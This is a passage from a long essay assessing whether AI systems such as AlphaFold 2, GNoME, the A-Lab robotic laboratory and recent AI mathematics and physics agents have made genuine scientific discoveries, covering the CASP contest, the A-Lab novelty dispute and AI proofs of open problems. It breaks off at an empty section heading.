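AlphaFold 2 is probably the best-known success of AI in science. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Researchers had determined almost none of these shapes by experiment. But people chose the problem, and the predictions do not explain why a protein has the shape it does.

A prediction can still be a discovery. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he predicted. Le Verrier gets much of the credit, although he did not see the planet himself. But he also explained why Uranus was off course, whereas a prediction system supplies only the equivalent of the planet's position. Whether that counts as a discovery depends on how hard the answer was to find, how well anyone has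 checked it, and how much of the work people did.

### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common types. Biochemists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of residues is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2021 researchers knew the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins and the sequences of billions (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). Even for human proteins, decades of experiments had found the structure of only 17 per cent of the residues (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*).

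Since a protein's sequence determines its shape, it should be possible to calculate the shape from the sequence. Researchers tried for half a century. Some simulated the physical forces between atoms, but this took too much computing even for medium-sized proteins. Others looked for clues in evolution. For example, residues 20 and 85 might touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and the other with a negative charge. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working unless another mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years the two positions tend to change together, so researchers can compare related proteins from many species to find which residues are likely to touch.

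*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how slowly the field advanced. By the early 1990s some researchers were reporting successes, but a few of these may have been "postdictions" of structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore started CASP, a blind contest held every two years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins with unreleased structures and invite teams to predict those structures. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which team made each one.

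The main score, GDT-TS, measures how close a model's residues are to their true positions. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. If P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A model scores 82 if 60 per cent of its residues are within 1 Å, 80 per cent within 2 Å, 90 per cent within 4 Å and 98 per cent within 8 Å. Very roughly, a score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and anything above 95 is as good as a model built from experimental data.

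The New York Times reported on an early contest under the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores then improved for a few years, but progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016. It resumed when researchers used deep learning to extract contacts and distances from the evolutionary record. DeepMind won the 2018 contest with the first AlphaFold, but its model was the best for only about a third of the targets.

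### How AlphaFold 2 works

For the 2020 contest, DeepMind built a completely different network. It starts with the protein's sequence and searches databases for related sequences from other organisms. One of these databases, which the team compiled, contained 2.2 billion sequences. The program lines up these sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. It can also use the structures of a few related proteins if experimenters have solved them.

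It sets up a second table with a cell for every pair of residues. For a protein of 300 residues, the table has 90,000 cells. As the calculation goes on, each cell accumulates information about how its two residues are placed relative to each other.

A part of the network called the Evoformer passes information between the two tables in 48 successive blocks. If columns 20 and 85 of the alignment change together, the network uses that evidence to update the cell for the pair. The table of pairs then influences how the network weighs the sequences in the alignment. The Evoformer also compares pairs in groups of three, because distances have to be consistent. If residue A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 Å apart. Jumper's team designed the network so that two sides of each triangle help to update the third, but did not write the rule about distances into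 it as a fixed constraint.

The next part, the structure module, produces three-dimensional coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them into place. It can break the chain temporarily, which lets it adjust one region without disturbing the rest. The network then uses its output as new input and repeats the process, for four passes in all. For one bacterial protein, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks, but for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end.

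The network also estimates how accurate its prediction is at each residue, on a scale from 0 to 100. On 10,795 protein chains released after its training data ended, the correlation between this confidence score and the true accuracy was 0.76. Biologists can therefore use the score to judge which parts of a predicted structure to rely on.

DeepMind trained the network on protein structures released up to 30 April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters deposit them. Because the supply was limited, DeepMind also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 other sequences. It then trained a new version from scratch on a mixture of the experimental structures and the predictions with high confidence scores.

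### Accuracy in the CASP14 contest

The fourteenth CASP contest, in 2020, received 146 entries. This is how AlphaFold 2 compared with its closest rivals on 87 protein domains, the compact units into which many proteins fold:

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in the backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error across all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Mean TM-score (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.74 |
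| Mean TM-score on the 23 hardest targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The error figures come from Jumper and colleagues, who left out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues for every team. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The TM-scores, another measure of similarity, come from *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review that compared several leading entries. The group of David Baker, who later shared the Nobel Prize with AlphaFold's makers, came second on that measure.

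AlphaFold 2's median GDT-TS was 92.4. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, put that in the range of experimental structures, though it is slightly below their rough threshold of 95. AlphaFold 2's lead was largest on the hardest targets, where it usually scored above 80 and its best rival below 60.

AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median backbone error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative in the training data. But it relied on evolutionary data as well as the protein's own sequence, and its predictions were much worse for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. They were also much worse for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

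### A receptor that had defeated its discoverers

Work on the protein Af1503 by Lupas's group, at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology in Tübingen, shows what the predictions could do in a laboratory. Af1503 is a receptor from the cell membrane of the microbe *Archaeoglobus fulgidus*. The group had recorded the pattern that X-rays made after passing through crystals of the protein, but had failed for almost a decade to work out the protein's structure from that pattern.

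The difficulty, a familiar one in crystallography, was that a detector records the strength of each scattered X-ray beam but not its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. Crystallographers need the phases to calculate the positions of the atoms. One solution, molecular replacement, takes approximate phases from a model of the protein and then improves them against the data. This works only if the model is already close to the protein's true structure.

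In August 2020 the contest's organisers and assessors met online to discuss the results from an anonymous entrant, group 427. One assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated. Lupas's group in Tübingen then offered Af1503 as a target, because nobody could cheat on a structure that had not yet been solved. Group 427, which turned out to be AlphaFold 2, submitted a model with a GDT-TS of around 80, against about 55 for the next best. Lupas's group readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's model. The other models had a good overall shape but too many local errors to be much help.

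This is good evidence for counting a prediction as a discovery. The prediction was new, the group already had independent data that could have refuted it, and the experts had been stuck without it. But the experts had chosen the protein, grown the crystals and collected the data, and another method might eventually have supplied the phases.

Lupas and colleagues feared that structure prediction had been too hard for the human mind, since some of the brightest people in the field had worked on it for decades with many billions of dollars of public money. If they are right, AlphaFold 2 is the clearest example so far of what Kitano predicted, a machine that finds patterns in biology that people cannot.

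One proposed reason for AlphaFold's success is that training removed human bias. DeepMind adjusted every part of the network together to improve the final structure, instead of having people specify the intermediate steps. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the published design relied heavily on human knowledge of evolution and geometry. People understood the problem well enough to build a system that could do a calculation they could not do themselves.

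### The case against calling it a discovery

King's objection that people set up the whole task for a prediction system is especially strong for AlphaFold, because people also chose a problem on which success would be easy to recognise. Moult told Scientific American, in *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. The company did not have to invent the test or collect the data. Rothman (2023) observes in *Starting at Go* that the achievement was built on decades of experimental work and statistical methods that had accumulated gradually.

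Few scientific questions come with as much prepared in advance as the one AlphaFold was built to answer. A biologist who asks why some people's immune systems attack their own nerves has no archive of 100,000 correct answers and no contest for testing predictions. Choosing a question that data can answer is part of doing science, and people made that choice for AlphaFold.

Another objection is that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final structure but doesn't show how the protein reaches it. A protein's sequence also determines how it folds, how it moves as conditions change, and which molecules it binds. Lupas and colleagues say that these are all essential to what proteins do but were outside AlphaFold 2's scope. DeepMind trained it to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, and that structure may be only one of several that the protein adopts in a cell.

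AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures very well, but this is a narrower problem than "protein folding" suggests. The assessors dismissed as semantics the complaint that a real solution would require understanding. That is fair for someone who needs the structure of one enzyme, but how a chain finds its shape is still unexplained.

David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half "for protein structure prediction". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), called both achievements discoveries. It described AlphaFold 2 as a model that Hassabis and Jumper had presented and had used to help predict the structures. The Academy therefore accepted that working out how to predict something can be a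 discovery, and it treated the people as the discoverers. This choice does not settle who deserves the credit, because a program is not eligible for the prize. The better argument for crediting people is that the prize honoured a method, which people invented.

The prize came only four years after the contest. By then more than two million people had used AlphaFold 2. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which runs the public database with DeepMind, now counts over three million users, including researchers working on a malaria vaccine and on hardier crops.

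### Successors in 2026

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the predictions to how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and potential drugs. Other systems have since overtaken it. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its own system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test, which used unfamiliar cases of proteins bound to small molecules. The company has not released the model.

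Three months later Biohub (2026), a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2, an open model that works with a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that Biohub published 1.1 billion structures predicted with ESMFold2, over 800 million more than the AlphaFold database holds. Many are of proteins from microbes known only from fragments of DNA in soil or seawater.

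Biohub's researchers searched this atlas and found that CRISPR proteins, which bacteria use for defence, resemble a gene-editing protein from a soil fungus. The researchers noticed this resemblance themselves, using structures supplied by the model. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, wanted to know how well the model handles proteins very unlike those already known, because his team had found that the previous version did poorly on them. These proteins are also the most likely to lead to unexpected discoveries.

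Scientific American reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team, and Jumper had already announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Moult thought the company had finished what it set out to do, but said that a "whole string" of related problems remained. Researchers still struggle to predict how a protein switches between shapes, or how other molecules will bind to it as it changes. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, DeepMind's head of AI for science, Pushmeet Kohli, said that the company used to concentrate on single grand challenges. It now also works on general systems that help scientists and may one day automate parts of research, which is a move from prediction systems towards agents.

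No drug developed with these prediction systems has been approved yet. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion in November, it reported good preclinical results but was still preparing its first drug candidates for human trials.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

AlphaFold's success encouraged similar work on inorganic crystals, the materials in batteries, magnets and computer chips. Researchers usually want to predict whether a proposed crystal would be stable, meaning that no other arrangement of the same atoms, including a mixture of several substances, has lower energy. Chemists express this as a decomposition energy, which is negative if the crystal is stable at absolute zero and positive if it would tend to break down into something else.

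Before DeepMind introduced GNoME in late 2023, experimenters had catalogued about 20,000 crystals that pass this test according to calculations. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the paper that introduced GNoME, reports that researchers had raised the total to 48,000 by swapping elements in known crystals and calculating the energy of the results. GNoME automated this process and scaled it up. It generates candidate crystals, and a neural network estimates which are likely to be stable. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics then checks the best ones, and the results become new training data for the network. DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals and released about 385,000 of them.

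GNoME provided some evidence that AI can go beyond its training data. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reported that GNoME had learned from crystals with up to four elements and then found stable ones with five or six, which people had found difficult to discover.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the proposed compounds and found "scant evidence" of any that were new, credible and useful all at once. A list may contain compounds that chemists already know, compounds that nobody could make, and compounds that would be of no interest even if made. By Nordén's criteria for a prizeworthy discovery, finding a stable crystal with no known use is not much of an achievement.

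GNoME's predictions were also checked less rigorously than AlphaFold's. The assessors of CASP14 compared predictions with structures measured in a laboratory, whereas most of GNoME's crystals had been checked only by another calculation. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, notes that chemists had by then made only several hundred of the millions of stable structures AI had identified. The structures that have not been made are best regarded as hypotheses.

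### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was an attempt to turn such hypotheses into materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. People gave the lab a list of target compounds that were calculated to be stable and should survive in air. For each target, a model trained on published recipes looked for similar known compounds and proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and another model chose the temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Other models used those measurements to work out what the product contained.

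When the target compound made up less than half of the product, the laboratory tried something else. The yield was poor for one target, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, because the ingredients first formed two other compounds that had little tendency to react further. The software chose ingredients that reacted by a different route, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. People had supplied the chemical principles behind this choice, but the software applied them to its own results.

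In November 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. It made two more with some human help. At that rate one laboratory could add hundreds of materials a year.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected almost at once, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to check all 43. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024), concluded that none was new. They thought the laboratory had misidentified most of its products, and that chemists already knew the few it had identified correctly.

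Much of the trouble came from disorder, in which different elements are scattered at random over the same positions in a crystal. For example, potassium can replace some of the sodium in table salt (sodium chloride). The databases behind the A-Lab contained only ordered crystals, in which every element has its own positions, so an ordered version of a known disordered material looked like a new compound. Leeman and colleagues thought that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably of this kind, and they noticed similar cases in a small sample of GNoME's predictions.

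X-rays often cannot distinguish the two versions, especially when the elements that swap places have similar numbers of electrons. A careful researcher therefore claims a new material only if no known one would explain the measurements equally well. The critics found that the A-Lab had not ruled out known materials. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the lab's analysis was at a "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner of Florida State University, who was not involved, admired the approach but agreed about the problem. Many of the lab's products had given identical X-ray patterns, and the software had classified them as new compounds because their compositions differed.

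A later study, *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, suggests that some of this was avoidable. It presents a program that measures how far a crystal's geometry is from that of every crystal in a database. Within a few seconds, the program found close matches for all 43 of the A-Lab's materials, two of which had the same composition as an existing entry. A close match does not prove that two materials are the same, but it can help a chemist decide which existing entries to check.

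Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab team, replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023 with further data. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it does not support the claim of novelty, because a laboratory must be able to recognise known materials to establish that it has found a new one.

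In a later *Author Correction* in Nature, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the A-Lab's software, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray data by hand, and reviewers assessed the work. After removing one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, the team counted 36 successes, 17 failures and four inconclusive results among 57 targets.

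The two sides still disagree about what some of the powders contained. In the corrected paper, the team maintains that the measurements for all 36 make sense only if the target is present. But the team counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, so in many cases it could be right that the synthesis succeeded while its critics are also right that the powder is a known material. On either account, the A-Lab has not shown that it discovered anything.

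Most of the A-Lab's failures involved reactions that were too slow, and people obtained the targets from two of the failed samples by regrinding them and heating them further. In three cases the team suspected that the predictions were wrong. The calculations had made one well-known compound look highly unstable, so a rival that probably cannot exist looked stable. Over the narrow range of targets the team chose, decomposition energy showed no clear relation to whether the A-Lab could make a compound. Passing GNoME's main test is therefore a poor guide to which of its best candidates a chemist could produce.

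### How the systems measure up

AlphaFold 2 comes closest to meeting reading 1, which requires a machine to do the decisive work in one finding of prize quality. It supplied the essential hypothesis for the structure of Af1503, which would probably have remained unsolved for some time otherwise. A single structure can be important enough for a Nobel Prize. Max Perutz and John Kendrew shared one in 1962 for the structures of haemoglobin and myoglobin, the proteins that carry and store oxygen. The structure of Af1503 is not that important. The achievement that did win a prize was the AlphaFold 2 method, and people did the decisive work on it. AlphaFold 2 therefore falls just short of reading 1, although someone who counts the 200 million structures as a single finding could fairly say that it meets reading 1. It does not meet reading 2 or 3, because it can solve only one kind of problem and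 people have to choose the problems.

AlphaFold's successors are more accurate and cover more molecules, but that does not change their position. If one of them predicts a structure that reveals the cause of a major disease, it could satisfy reading 1 without being any more autonomous.

GNoME meets none of the readings so far. One of its crystals might prove to be a room-temperature superconductor, and GNoME could then fairly be credited with proposing it. Until someone makes and measures such a material, the case for GNoME's significance rests on how many crystals it has predicted.

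The A-Lab had far more autonomy than either, since it chose and interpreted its own experiments within a fixed task, which is level 3 on King's scale. Yet it has the weakest claim to a discovery and also fails all three readings. AlphaFold 2, at level 1, changed a whole field because experimenters could check its answers against measurements. The A-Lab had to judge its own results, and Latturner advised that until such systems can account for disorder, "a knowledgeable human is needed" to determine what they have made.

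## AI results in mathematics and theoretical physics

Mathematicians can avoid the A-Lab's difficulty in judging its own results, because a computer can check a proof step by step. AI has advanced further in mathematics than in any laboratory science. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, although Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. Fourteen months later, AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and by the end of November 2026 it had solved several more.

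### Why checking is cheap

In a proof, every step must follow from a definition, an assumption or an earlier step. For example, if a and b are even numbers, then a = 2j and b = 2k for some whole numbers j and k. Therefore a + b = 2(j + k), which is also even. A program can confirm that each step obeys the rules of algebra without any information about the proof's purpose.

Lean is the best-known program for checking proofs. Its users write definitions, a theorem and its proof in a special language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Mathematicians relied on it before AI could do research. In 2021, the renowned mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

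Lean is an almost perfect verifier for an AI system, which can try many proofs and keep only those that pass. The system can therefore be wrong 999 times in 1,000 and still be useful. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that worked this way and solved nine open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, losing only computing time on its failed attempts.

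Lean cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every whole number above one. The proof is then trivial (10 = 2 + 8, for example), and Lean will accept it. People therefore have to read the theorem and its definitions, but these may fill only a page even when the proof is millions of lines long.

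A formal proof need not contain new mathematics. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to translate a proof into Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude translated a proof in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

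### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side gives the forces that cause it. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time.

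On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found a flow that blows up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most of their colleagues were using computer simulations to look for flows that might blow up, the two worked without computers and combined infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved, into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade".

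In a simplified picture, such a cascade could reach infinite speed through a series of ever smaller whirlpools, each spinning twice as fast as the one before. The first lasts half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The whole series fits into one second, and the speed grows without limit.

The difficulty was keeping the outside force smooth, as the Millennium problem requires. This means that its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and every further derivative must stay finite. Suppose each layer is half as wide as the last and needs a force a quarter as strong. The slope is roughly the strength divided by the width, so it halves from layer to layer. The second derivative divides by the width again, so it stays the same, while the third doubles with every layer and grows without limit. The total force is therefore not smooth, even though the force in each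 layer is. To make it smooth, the strength has to shrink faster than any power of the width, while the flow still speeds up.

By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved that solutions to a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up under a rough force. OpenAI's agents found a blow-up for the full Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. Smithsonian Magazine describes it as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti.

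OpenAI first set nearly 100 agents to work on the Euler equations for about 50 hours, then about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes equations. The larger group exchanged almost five million messages and had a proof after 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

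People did more than choose the problem. OpenAI started work on it because of rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved a Millennium problem. The pair had instead used several AI models to prove a smooth-force blow-up for the Euler equations, which they announced 12 hours before OpenAI's result. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have gained access to work the pair had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American, and conceded that the pair had proved the Euler result first.

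Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. But OpenAI's agents took the step that had stopped these experts, and a decisive proof is one of the contributions that would satisfy reading 1. It is harder to say what would have happened without the agents. Buckmaster and Alpöge were close behind and announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result in November, but they were also using AI.

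### Two hypotheses about the speed of algorithms

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −9, −4, 1, 3, 8, three do, since −9 + 1 + 8 = 0. The usual method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The usual method takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades of failing to reduce these exponents, computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that it can't be done. They then showed that many other problems were at least as hard as one of these two.

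*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, based on an algorithm that Claude discovered. The hypotheses had ruled out any reduction in the exponents, however small. The speedup is far too small to be useful. Even without the method's enormous overheads, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new method halved the work. Dozens of related problems now have faster methods as well, including one used to compare the structures of RNA molecules.

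The proof turns both problems into a third that is easier to picture. Suppose there are N people in London and N in Paris, and each has some of D possible hobbies, where D is tiny compared with N. Given a list of N²/√D pairs, each with one person from each city, the task is to find how many hobbies each pair shares.

| Method | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|
| Compare the hobbies of each listed pair | N² × √D |
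| Calculate the answer for every possible pair at once | N² |
| Claude's algorithm, as improved in the paper | N² / D^0.063 |

The second method is matrix multiplication. One matrix is a table of the Londoners' hobbies, another is a table of the Parisians', and their product gives the number of hobbies each Londoner shares with each Parisian. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger tables can be cut into blocks and the trick used again on each block, so the reduction in multiplications builds up. Arnold Schönhage later found a way to calculate two small products at once with ten multiplications, and Don Coppersmith built a method on it in 1982.

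Coppersmith's method branches at every stage like a tree, with the multiplications at the tips. Claude's algorithm visits only the tips that the listed pairs need. This saves work for two reasons. First, each addition that prepares the tips uses only one table, London or Paris, so the algorithm can do it once and reuse the result. Second, each pair needs one tip of its own but shares each of its other tips with many pairs. The list therefore needs only about N²/D^(1/18) tips, fewer than the number of possible pairs.

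The result may be a recombination of existing ideas, since all the ingredients were more than 40 years old, but the best people in the field had missed it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, leading experts on matrix multiplication, had tried something similar with newer identities and failed. Earlier researchers had also found ways to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into problems like the one about hobbies, but they did it to show that such problems were hard.

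An Anthropic employee was using an internal model to study open problems in cryptography and asked it to verify and improve some constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It produced 16 million tokens in the session with no human input.

Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one part of the argument with known results, worked out further consequences and wrote a paper that non-specialists can partly follow. An Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean.

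The discovery meets King's condition for substantive credit, since the machine supplied the essential idea and the experts had failed to find it. It also comes closer to reading 2 than the Navier–Stokes proof does, because the system went beyond its task and answered a more important question. However, trying to break a construction is a normal way to verify it, so the new question was close to the original one.

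### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but not at regular intervals. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any number x. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a property of a related function, the zeta function, that would keep the errors small forever. If Riemann was right, then for every x above 2,657 the error is less than

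√x × ln(x) / 8π

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a trillion, this comes to about 1.1 million. Computers had confirmed the pattern as far as they could reach, but no amount of counting could show that it never fails.

Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge said he began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the search towards an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions related to the zeta function.

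The human had a larger role here than in the cryptography session. Alpöge had been interested in the problem since he was a student, and he had also worked with Claude on the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the conjecture's July solution. Claude had also worked on the Riemann hypothesis earlier in the year. In August Anthropic published a partial result about the zeta function, an unintended by-product of a request to prove the whole hypothesis. Without a log of the November search, outsiders cannot tell whether Alpöge's guidance or Claude's suggestion was decisive, so the proof is a less certain example of reading 1 than the 3SUM algorithm.

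The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several different checking programs. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a short formal statement of the hypothesis, so people could know what the code proved without reading all of it.

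The proof has no human-readable version. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have little idea why, which matters to them because they value a proof partly for the methods it offers for other problems. In 2022, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz argued that transferring understanding between biological and artificial intelligence would become a fundamental challenge.

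The problem may not stay obscure for long. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams turned a machine's algorithm into a readable paper within weeks, though that was a much smaller job.

Skeptics of AI's successes often object that companies announce the famous problems their systems solve but not the ones they fail to solve. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that this objection no longer works, because for three decades beforehand, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the test of dangerously advanced AI. Forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035. Mowshowitz also mentions a mathematician working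 on a different possible proof, now 940 pages long, who says it is far from ready.

### The nine-loop challenge

Particle physicists use formulas called scattering amplitudes to predict what happens when particles collide. They calculate these in stages known as loops, and each extra loop makes the result more precise but much harder to find. In a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force, one such formula has six terms at one loop and 1.7 billion at eight, an average increase of about 16 times per loop (Wilhelm, 2024, *Using Transformers to Compute Scattering Amplitudes*).

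AI has already produced one new result in theoretical physics. In February 2026, OpenAI and physicists at several universities showed that certain amplitudes, long assumed to be zero, are nonzero under one special condition. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 conjectured the formula for these amplitudes and an internal OpenAI model proved it.

Matt von Hippel, a science journalist who used to work on amplitudes, wanted to see something harder. His post *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), on the blog 4 gravitons, listed several unsolved problems. One was to find the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, the simplified theory in Wilhelm's example. The idea came partly from the physicist Anastasia Volovich, who had proposed this calculation in June as a benchmark for any "AI takeover".

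The problem required no new ideas in principle, but von Hippel thought the known method would need far more computing power than academics can usually get. An AI system with an academic's resources would therefore have to find a way to avoid that calculation. Von Hippel considered this a better test than one of originality, because critics often dismiss the most frightening predictions about AI by arguing that what they describe would take too much computing.

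Some Anthropic employees read the post and solved the nine-loop problem within about a month, using Claude Science and no internal model. In a second post, *It Got to My Field* (4 gravitons), von Hippel put the computing cost at roughly $1,000. At least 90 per cent of that was for the language model, so the calculation itself cost no more than about $100. Another group got most of the way to the same result at around the same time, with much less help from AI.

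The hard part was following a long and intricate procedure without making a mistake, which Claude Science could do with little guidance. There was no computing barrier for it to overcome. Von Hippel concluded that the result shows little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs but a lot about what a physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do. He also thought the result would have been impossible six months earlier.

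Anthropic paid von Hippel to write about the result for its website, and von Hippel had not seen the logs. But the answer was particularly easy to verify, and other physicists can try similar problems with the same product.

Von Hippel suggested, as a rule of thumb, that AI can probably solve a problem if physicists cannot solve it themselves but think someone with better programming skills or expertise in another field could. He thinks quantum gravity is different because progress depends on "which bullets you're willing to bite". Physicists would have to choose which strange consequences of a theory to accept, and there is no recipe for deciding.

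### From proofs to experiments

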